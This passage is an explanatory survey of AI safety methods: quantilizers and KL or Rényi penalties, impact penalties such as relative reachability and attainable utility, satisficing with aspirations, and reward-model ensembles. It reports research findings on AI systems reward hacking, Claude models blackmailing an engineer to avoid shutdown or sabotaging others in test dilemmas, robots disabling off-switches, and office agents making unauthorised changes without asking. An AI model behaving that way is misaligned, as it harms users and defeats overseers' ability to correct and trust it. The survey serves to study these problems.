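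### Between imitation and maximisation

A quantilizer limits how much likelier any single action can become. The KL penalty that developers commonly use for language models instead limits the average departure from the base policy. Taylor, who posts as jessicata, describes a family of penalties that includes both in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (2016). The system chooses a policy P to maximise

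average score − γ × D_α(P ‖ Q)

where Q is the base policy and γ is the strength of the penalty. A very large γ produces imitation and a very small one produces maximisation. The Rényi divergence is

D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) × log(average of (P/Q)^(α − 1))

with the average taken over the actions that P produces. The number α sets how heavily the penalty counts actions that have become much likelier than before. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the KL divergence, and the best policy multiplies each action's base probability by exp(score/γ). As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P/Q, and the best policy is a quantilizer. Values in between give policies in between. At α = 0, as a commenter noted, the system is essentially a pure maximiser.

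The table shows the size of each penalty in the example with 10,000 actions, using natural logarithms. It assumes that the system takes the disastrous action more often than the base policy does but otherwise behaves as usual.

| Chance of disaster | α = 1 (KL) | α = 2 | α = ∞ (quantilizer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.68 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 |

In the first row, the disaster is 100 times as likely as under the base policy, but the KL penalty is almost zero because the system still behaves normally 99 percent of the time.

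This weakness matters most when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, whose title states that a KL penalty doesn't mitigate such errors. For example, suppose the base policy gives a certain faulty answer one time in a trillion, and the proxy scores that answer at a million. A system that gives it one time in a thousand gains about 1,000 in average proxy score with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.02, even though its answers are no better.

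A stricter penalty can prevent an AI system from completing a task it is able to do, as Taylor illustrates with Sudoku. Suppose a person and an AI system can both solve the puzzles, but the system can't solve them the way a person does. If its attempts to imitate the person succeed once in a million tries, a quantilizer based on those attempts with q = 0.01 succeeds at most once in 10,000. A lower α allows the system to solve the puzzle by its own method, but no longer ensures that the method resembles a person's.

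### Comparing the states a policy visits

The base policy can also help to define reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call an objective a proxy if its scores are positively correlated with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The first condition excludes objectives that were never reasonable, such as the exact opposite of the true reward. Under the second, a mediocre result counts as reward hacking only if it is worse than the base policy's.

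One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop on the ramps for long, so the correlation in their driving could not be used to predict this result.

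They prove that a system improves on the base policy by at least

(1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and both gains are measured in standard deviations of the rewards under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of P/Q minus 1, where P and Q now describe how often the system and the base policy visit each state and take each action there. It increases with the Rényi divergence at α = 2.

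Suppose r is 0.8. If χ² is 0.25 and the proxy gain is 0.45, the true gain is at least (0.45 − 0.3)/0.8, or about 0.19. If the system goes further, to a χ² of 4 and a proxy gain of 1, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The theorem also requires that the system do only things the base policy might do.

Most penalties for language models compare only the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compare visited states because small changes in action can add up. Suppose a base policy has a 1 percent chance of leaving a safe state at each step, and another policy has a 2 percent chance. The two act almost identically, but the second stays in the safe state for 50 steps on average instead of 100. In a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the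 base policy let blood glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

They prove that penalising any f-divergence between actions can fail to prevent reward hacking, however strong the penalty. But comparing visited states is harder, because nobody can directly calculate how often a large system will reach each one. So they train a classifier to distinguish the system's states and actions from the base policy's, much like the classifier in VICE that distinguished a robot's states from the exemplars.

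They tested the penalties on five tasks. The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs. Higher numbers are better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
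| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the pandemic task, the system set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions. In the tomato task, the proxy gave a robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered. Without a penalty, the system did worse than the base policy on every task. The χ² penalty on visited states and actions prevented this every time. In the blood glucose task, it produced a large improvement, while the KL penalty on actions produced none.

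These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each and reported the one with the best true reward, which designers usually can't measure. The theory gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires knowing r. In their tests, penalties on visited states worked well over a wider range of strengths, which would make a rough guess less risky.

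For the chatbot, comparing actions and comparing visited states give the same result, because it receives one prompt and writes one response. The advantage there came from replacing KL with χ². Compared with an action that is 10 times likelier than under the base policy, one that is 1,000 times likelier adds three times as much to the KL penalty each time it is used, but about 100 times as much to the χ² penalty. An agent that browses the web or runs code also reaches states that depend on how the outside world responds, so a penalty on its actions alone may miss the kind of drift that occurred with insulin.

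### Training on accounts of good conduct

Penalties keep a system near its base policy but don't improve that policy. Developers can try to improve it by training the system on accounts of good conduct. At the AI developer Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown, sabotage a competitor's work or frame someone for a crime.

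Training on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Kutasov and colleagues then produced new examples in which the assistant also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 percent.

Training the model to advise people produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data. In the training conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer against the constitution.

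The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit than the models trained on test-like dilemmas. Anthropic's products showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Training on test-like dilemmas therefore made the test a worse guide to the model's conduct, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

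In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because safety training hadn't covered situations where the model acts on its own, so the model relied on what it had learned from its first training texts, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude, which supports their explanation. If they are right, the stories worked by changing the base policy.

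The experiments suggest that explaining the reasons for good conduct helps, but Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of their methods work, which makes it hard to predict where those methods will fail. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. The researchers also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning reward hacking if later training rewards it.

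Unlike a quantilizer, a model trained this way has no mathematical limit on the harm it may do. But it can apply a principle in a situation that no example covers, whereas a quantilizer can only choose among actions its base policy might already take.

### The price of staying close

All these methods get their safety from staying near conduct that people know and trust, which limits what a system can achieve. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks result shows that a small departure can still be useful, but how useful depends on how good the base policy is. With the χ² penalty on visited states and actions, systems achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and blood glucose tasks, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. Laidlaw and colleagues can guarantee a nearly ideal result only if the base policy is itself nearly ideal. They also construct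 cases in which a better policy exists but their formula can't guarantee any improvement.

The limit is most severe for tasks that no one can do yet. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a system that acts like a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If only one in a million of the base policy's attempts would succeed, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably. Its expected harm could then be a million times that of the base policy. Accounts of good conduct are similarly limited, because people can write only about principles they can state and situations they can imagine.

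MIRI mentions that designers might get round this by naming a restricted domain where the quantilizer must have little impact and allowing it more freedom elsewhere, but they would have to know which domain needs protecting. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests adding the system's best results to its training data, so that the base policy gradually improves. People would ask for the work of a fairly good biologist, rather than the world's best, and let the standard rise over time.

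The post's author doubted that gradual change would make this safe, since a series of small steps could still lead from an average person to a dangerous system. The guarantee weakens with every step. If each round keeps the best tenth of the previous round's results, ten rounds could make an action ten billion times more likely than it was under the original base policy. People could check the results between rounds, but the system's safety would then depend on whether they noticed any problems.

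## Can the present world serve as the standard?

When people ask a robot for a cup of coffee, they also want the rest of the kitchen to stay as it is, but they rarely say so. Listing everything that should stay the same would take for ever. An impact penalty avoids the list by comparing the world after the system acts with a baseline state, and charging the system for the difference:

total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

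Here d measures how far the two states differ, and β sets how much the difference counts. The penalty discourages changes but does not forbid them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain this with a vase and an omelette. Suppose a robot loses 10 points for breaking anything, gains 1 point by walking through a vase instead of round it, and earns 50 points for making an omelette. It will walk round the vase but still break the eggs.

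### Three ways to measure a difference

Krakovna and colleagues tested such penalties in small worlds, including one called Box. In Box, a robot has to reach a goal, and a box that it can push but not pull blocks the way.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | robot | wall | wall |
| 2 | free | box | free | free |
| 3 | wall | free | free | free |
| 4 | wall | wall | free | goal |

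The robot gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move. On the shortest route, which takes five moves, the robot first pushes the box down into the corner at B3 and can never move it again. On a seven-move route, the robot goes round through A1 and A2 and pushes the box right to C2, where the robot can still move it. The designers would prefer the longer route, but it scores 43 points instead of 45.

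The simplest measure adds up the differences in chosen features of the world, such as the position of the box:

d = sum of wᵢ × |fᵢ(actual) − fᵢ(baseline)|

The weights wᵢ matter here, as they do for any distance from an exemplar. Both routes move the box by one square, so if each square counts equally, the penalty is the same for both and the robot takes the shorter route whatever the value of β.

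Designers could instead penalise the robot for making it impossible to return to the starting state. That fails too, because neither push is fully reversible. The robot can push the box back from C2 to B2, but then it stands on the wrong side of the box. Both routes get the maximum penalty, just as breaking one vase would get the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures how many possibilities an action closes off:

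d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(actual, x), 0)

R(s, x) measures how easily the system can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the system can get there at all and 0 if it can't. In Box, the robot and the box can occupy the 11 free squares in 110 arrangements. From the start, the robot can reach 60 of them. After pushing the box down, it can reach only 10, and after pushing it right, it can reach 47.

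Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the system a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalise any change in how well it could achieve them:

d = average over auxiliary goals i of |Vᵢ(actual) − Vᵢ(baseline)|

Vᵢ is the most the system could achieve on goal i if it tried. Suppose Box has six auxiliary goals, one for having the box on each square where the robot could leave it. Pushing the box down makes five of them impossible, and pushing it right makes one impossible.

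| Measure | Box pushed down | Box pushed right |
|---|---|---|
| Squares the box has moved | 1 | 1 |
| Start out of reach | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Attainable utility | 0.83 | 0.17 |

If β is 10 and the robot pays for each loss once, relative reachability reduces the value of the short route to about 40.5 and that of the long one to about 41.8, so the robot takes the long one. (This ignores the fact that reaching the goal ends the game.)

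The auxiliary goals needn't resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues argue that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to increase or decrease together. For example, a robot that breaks a factory's equipment makes it harder to manufacture almost anything, including whatever the owners ask for after correcting its instructions.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility also penalises gains. Penalising gains discourages a robot from avoiding shutdown, because a robot that has disabled its off-switch can achieve more than one that is off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also makes it harder for a system to bring about improvements.

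### Different from what?

The obvious baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the system. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state. A robot with this baseline therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt, even though its task has nothing to do with the sushi.

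Designers can avoid this interference by measuring deviations from the world as it would have been if the system had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to intervene. But this baseline can reward a system for undoing its own good work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and a robot earns a reward for rescuing it. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After rescuing the vase and collecting the reward, the robot can remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

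Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise baseline, which is the world as it would be if the system did nothing from this step on. The robot is penalised once, when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. But if it drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, a broken vase has become part of the baseline. The system therefore has to simulate what would follow from each action and from doing nothing, and compare the two futures.

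Even that misses some cases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the penalty is based on a simulation in which it does nothing afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the penalty is the same whether or not the robot closes the door, and it has no reason to do so. If the baseline were a world in which the robot had never acted, closing the door would reduce the penalty.

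They therefore recommend that older baseline and reward the system for keeping possible future tasks achievable, counting only tasks that would have been achievable if it had done nothing. To stop the robot from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, they suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent this might also outweigh real side effects, that many tasks are never complete, and that a system that keeps collecting rewards has a reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that no existing baseline both lets a robot close the door and stops it from returning the vase to the belt.

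Doing nothing can also be disastrous. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, and measured against that baseline, spilling coffee on the seats makes no difference. Lindner and colleagues think a baseline should describe safe behaviour, which someone may have to design for each task. The 2020 paper uses the baseline only to separate what the system causes from what would happen anyway, so the baseline can be a bad outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a related reference point that Kosoy proposed, the performance of a system that always hands the decision to a person. A car might use something similar if the person is paying attention.

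### What the experiments found

Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five small worlds, including Box and the vase on the belt. In the other three, a robot had to avoid bumping into a person who was pacing up and down, leave its off-switch alone, or let a pallet reach the person it was meant for. The table shows which designs produced the best behaviour.

| Design | Box | Pacing person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
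|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, but starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Same, but never-acted baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Same, but counting losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

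The failures match the faults of each baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. They drew the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in Box. All the designs in the table that used a penalty planned ahead with a perfect model of the world. A version of attainable utility preservation without such a model disabled the off-switch, because it looked one step ahead and detected only a small part of what that would change. In Turner and colleagues' example, the full difference is 250 points, but the system registered only 1.

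Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments had similar results, scored from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best possible. In Box, the robot scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with either relative reachability or attainable utility. In the sushi restaurant, it scored 0.8 without a penalty and 0 with either measure when the baseline was the starting state. A penalty with a badly chosen baseline can therefore be worse than no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues chose each β by looking at the robot's true performance, which designers of a real system usually can't do.

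These worlds have at most a few hundred states, and relative reachability compares every state with every other. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of coloured cells grow, spread and die. The system earned points for building or removing certain patterns. Disturbing green cells, which the reward ignored, counted as a side effect. A single auxiliary goal, which a small network produced from random exploration, was enough to reduce these side effects.

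| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Building among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A system with a simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects when removing red cells and when building among more green cells, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, that system wandered and usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues tested each system on the levels it had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. When they raised the penalty far enough, the system stopped moving.

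### When no weight works

In Box, relative reachability works for a wide range of β. Any value between about 6 and 360 makes the robot take the long route. Below that range the robot wedges the box in the corner, and above it the robot does better by standing still. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the system does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be so narrow that a designer misses it and goes directly from a system that does nothing to one that does damage.

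Sometimes no weight on the penalty works. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Suppose (the quantities are invented) that two reactions each earn 10 points, but one releases 2 kilograms of poison and the other 5 kilograms of oxygen. With a weight below 5 points per kilogram, the system chooses the poison because there is less of it. With a higher weight, it shuts the plant. No weight makes it choose the oxygen, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful waste from harmless waste. Designers would have to specify which waste is harmful, and the penalty was supposed to save them from doing that.

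Better prediction can lead a system to refuse to act. In a chaotic environment, almost any movement eventually changes the weather, and a system that can foresee this will find that everything it does has an enormous impact. Describing the world more coarsely helps a little, because the system no longer registers every gust of wind. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes, an idea they trace to Armstrong and Levinstein. Crossing a room changes which days will be stormy but hardly changes how likely a storm is. As of 2021, they knew of no one who had built a penalty this way.

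### Inferring what people value from a room

A system could avoid harmful changes and still make good ones if it knew which features of the world people care about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes inferring this from the world's present state, which is evidence of what people wanted because they have been acting in the world for a long time.

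In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the shortest path. The robot knows that taking this path would break the vase, but not that this matters. It also knows that Alice has been walking around the room and that the vase is intact. So for each thing she might want, it considers how likely the vase would be to have survived. The illustrative figures below start by giving three possibilities equal probability.

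| What Alice wants | Chance that the vase is intact | Probability after seeing it intact |
|---|---|---|
| An intact vase | 99% | 82.5% |
| She doesn't care | 20% | 16.7% |
| A broken vase | 1% | 0.8% |

If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have walked into it by now, and if she wanted it broken, she would have broken it on purpose. The robot concludes that she wants it intact and walks around it. The robot can't infer her preference about the carpet in the same way, because the carpet looks the same whether or not she likes walking on it.

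Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works with a continuous range of preferences. It gives each feature of the room a weight and looks for the weights that maximise

P(room | weights) = sum over possible pasts of P(past and room | weights)

It assumes that Alice usually chose the actions that served her best. The robot then adds the inferred reward to its task reward.

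The researchers compared this with two impact penalties. In a room with a moving toy train, a robot penalised for any change from the starting state immediately broke the train to keep it in one place. Robots using relative reachability or the new method left it alone. In another room, the train needed a fresh battery to keep running, but the robot's reward covered only the door. Both penalties treated the use of a battery as a side effect, so the robot did not use one and the train stopped. With the new method, the robot saw that one battery was missing and the train was running, inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the other battery.

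The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Even if she didn't care about the vase, she would have left it intact perhaps 98 percent of the time, so finding it intact gave the robot almost no evidence that she cared, and the robot broke it. Both penalties protected this vase. The method also protected it when the robot didn't know where Alice had started, because the robot then considered routes that passed close to the vase.

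The robot also needed an exact model of its small world, and researchers had chosen the features by hand. A deeper limit is that people value some things that nobody arranged, and a system couldn't infer those values from people's efforts. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents can change emails, calendars and files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures their side effects on 201 office tasks by checking every change an agent makes against a list of changes the user has authorised. The standard is therefore what the user has permitted, not the earlier state of the records. In one type of task, a user asks an agent to reply to a customer's email about a power cut, and the agent sends the reply but also makes an unauthorised comment on a related internal ticket.

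Across 11 models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two had the same subject. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but they went ahead without asking in 38.8 percent of them. When the request was clear, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Task success alone would not have shown the difference between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4. Both achieved the goal about 88 percent of the time, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent.

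*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tried an explicit penalty. Its agents asked one another for favours, some of which could harm a team that wasn't present. Penalising that harm reduced the share of these risky favours that did damage from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. If both figures refer to the same requests, harmful favours fell from about 34 to 17 per hundred requests while harmless ones rose from about 43 to 54, so the penalty did more than make agents refuse.

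Other researchers focus on whether an agent can undo its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can reverse, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither reverse nor compensate for. If a user changes their mind after an action of the last kind, the agent may be unable to satisfy the new request. Relative reachability is based on the same idea, but this approach doesn't require counting states. *POLAR* (2026) scores reversibility before the agent acts. A tool call scores highest if another call reverses it, lower if the remedy loses something, and 0 if it has an effect outside the system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers.

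Most of this work tests agents or restrains them after training. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) instead trains them on examples of actions to avoid, but none of its models learned to ask which contact a user meant.

### Is the present worth keeping?

The main objection to impact penalties is that the present is far from ideal, and a system penalised for every change will help preserve existing faults. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system that, while doing something else, discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. It should obviously use this method, but the penalty discourages it from doing so. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) give the more ordinary example of a robot that buys coffee instead of making it, because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine. Their own method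 has a version of the problem. If Alice's room is messy, the robot may infer that she doesn't value tidiness, which conflicts with a request to clean the room.

Defenders can reply that people know they can live in the present world, but don't know this about most of the worlds a powerful system could create. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that doing nothing is so often a good choice because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so most changes would make it worse. Neth's Actual Balance condition relies on a similar judgement. A penalty also protects things that nobody arranged or thought to mention, such as oxygen, if the measure of deviation covers them. It still allows improvement, because people can ask for a change and reward it enough to outweigh the penalty.

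This reply is strongest for the starting-state baseline, under which robots take sushi from customers. The other baselines preserve the course the world is already on. If a patient collapses in front of a cleaning robot and will die unless it acts, a penalty on any deviation from that course discourages the robot from calling for help. A penalty that counted only losses would not discourage the call, but it would not give the robot a reason to make it either.

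## Can an agent aim for enough, or have its goal revised?

Satisficing means accepting any option that reaches a set level, without searching for the best one. People usually shop for apples this way, stopping when they have enough. The designers of an AI system can keep the same scoring method but ask the system to reach a set score instead of the highest possible one.

Satisficing sets a minimum but doesn't exclude extreme ways of reaching it. A robot that must bring home at least six apples can buy six or strip an orchard, and both plans meet the goal. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximise, points out that a satisficer would still accept a plan that maximises. Giving no credit for extra apples doesn't fully solve this, because if the robot then maximises its chance of having six, it has a reason to collect spares and guard them.

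*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a reward with a built-in limit, modelled on hunger. Other researchers had proposed such rewards as safer targets because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions. The agent earns a reward whenever a drive falls. If hunger falls from 10 to 4 and then to 0, the rewards are 6 and 4, and no route from 10 to 0 can earn more than 10. In several tasks, a standard learning system still exploited the signal by relieving the drive without doing the work that the drive stood for, which a limit on total reward does not prevent.

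### Aspirations

SatisfIA replaces the minimum with an aspiration, a set of constraints that can exclude outcomes with too much of something as well as those with too little. In the simplest version, the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen number.

In one of the project's examples, an agent at home wants apples from a market. It can walk, which always gets it there before closing time, or take public transport, which does so two times out of three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Before it starts, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected number of apples that each action allows.

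| Action | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |

The agent then repeats four steps:

1. For each action, it finds the value in the action's range that is closest to its aspiration.
2. It picks two actions, one with a value at or below the aspiration and one with a value at or above it. They can be the same action.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration.
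4. It acts, sees where it has ended up and sets a new aspiration. If the old value lay a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new one lies a quarter of the way up the range that is now possible.

With an aspiration of one apple, the agent could mix staying at home (value 0) with walking (value 3). It would walk one time in three and buy a single pack on each walk, averaging one apple.

With an aspiration of three, the agent could take public transport. Three is halfway up that action's range, so if the agent reaches the market, its new aspiration is 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6. It therefore tosses a coin to decide between buying one pack and two. It comes home with zero, three or six apples, each a third of the time. The average is three, as intended, but an agent that walked and bought one pack would get three apples every time.

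SatisfIA proves that the method achieves the aspiration on average whenever the agent predicts the world correctly and the aspiration is within the range possible at the start. The probabilities in step 3 preserve the average within each decision. Step 4 preserves it from one decision to the next, because the ranges of the possible next situations, plus anything gained on the way, average out to the action's range.

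An agent could get the same guarantee much more simply by choosing at random whether to maximise or minimise the quantity, with probabilities that give the right average. SatisfIA warns that an agent using this method to restore the pre-industrial climate might cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. An agent that chooses step by step can instead take moderate actions where they exist.

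Hitting an exact number still requires a very precise policy, so the project recommends an acceptable range, such as five to seven apples. The agent passes the whole range from one decision to the next and never lets an action's range become wider than the one it started from.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities at once. A user might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The possible results form a shape instead of a range. The algorithm approximates this shape with a simpler one, a triangle for two quantities or a tetrahedron for three, whose corners are each the expected result of a known policy. For each action, it moves a copy of the set of acceptable results into the shape of results that action allows, and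 shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. It then chooses between actions at random so that the average result stays acceptable.

The quantities can also be probabilities, such as at least a 90 percent chance of finishing a job and at most a 0.1 percent chance of starting a fire. The agent never combines the quantities into one score.

### Which acceptable action?

Usually very few policies will maximise a score, but many will satisfy an aspiration. SatisfIA aims to use this freedom to choose safer actions. Its first attempts show how hard it is to define a safer action.

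In another example, an agent has a week to end up with 14 apples, and each day it can harvest or eat up to six. One rule favours actions that keep the aspiration near the middle of what is possible afterwards, so the agent harvests the maximum on the first two days. Another rule favours small daily changes, so the agent does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth and then has to harvest six on each of the last two. Adding the two rules together still makes the agent harvest the maximum on the first day. All three rules fail because they look only one step ahead.

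The project therefore also proposes broader criteria. One is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. In a world without chance events, this is the natural logarithm of the number of different courses of events the agent could bring about. Disordering potential is about 6.9 when 1,000 courses are possible and about 2.3 when ten are. An agent that prefers low values has a reason not to take control of something like a power grid, even if it doesn't plan to misuse the grid. Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned from people.

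Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these criteria, since a safety measure is also a proxy and may leave something out. Instead, the agent chooses at random, and an action becomes exponentially less likely as its safety score gets worse. They hope, as with quantilizers, that a random choice among adequate actions is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

The guarantee covers only the quantities the designers name, so an agent with an aspiration to restore the pre-industrial temperature could satisfy it by ending agriculture. The method also requires a decision rule that programmers write by hand and keep separate from the agent's model of the world, whereas a single trained neural network combines the two. SatisfIA leaves for later the problem that an agent might cause other agents to maximise something. As of 2024, the project had proofs, prototype software and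 simulations in simple environments.

### Several proxies at once

Another way to avoid relying on one score is to use several. Language-model developers can train a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. In the invented example below, five reward models score three answers.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
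| Sound | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fools one model | 2 | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Fools every model | 2 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging the models' scores lets one mistaken model push the second answer above the sound one. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevents this, but no rule helps with the third answer.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared these three rules. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a large reward model as the true goal, but in some tests they also made a quarter of the training labels wrong, because people often disagree about which answer is better. When the system kept the best of up to 12,500 answers, those chosen by ensembles of five scored about 30 percent higher on the true goal than those chosen by single models on average, and about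 75 percent higher when some labels were wrong. The true score never started to fall with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did with the mean when some labels were wrong.

Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't prevent it unless the researchers added a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which substantially lowered performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computing resources the approach needs by giving one reward model three separate outputs.

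Later work focused on mistakes that the reward models share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members were pre-trained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But even these ensembles allowed some kinds of reward hacking, because every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models are unbiased, the result of optimising their average approaches the ideal as the ensemble grows, and the upper bound on the gap halves each time the number of models quadruples. If the models share a bias, they lead the system towards the same wrong preferences.

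Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

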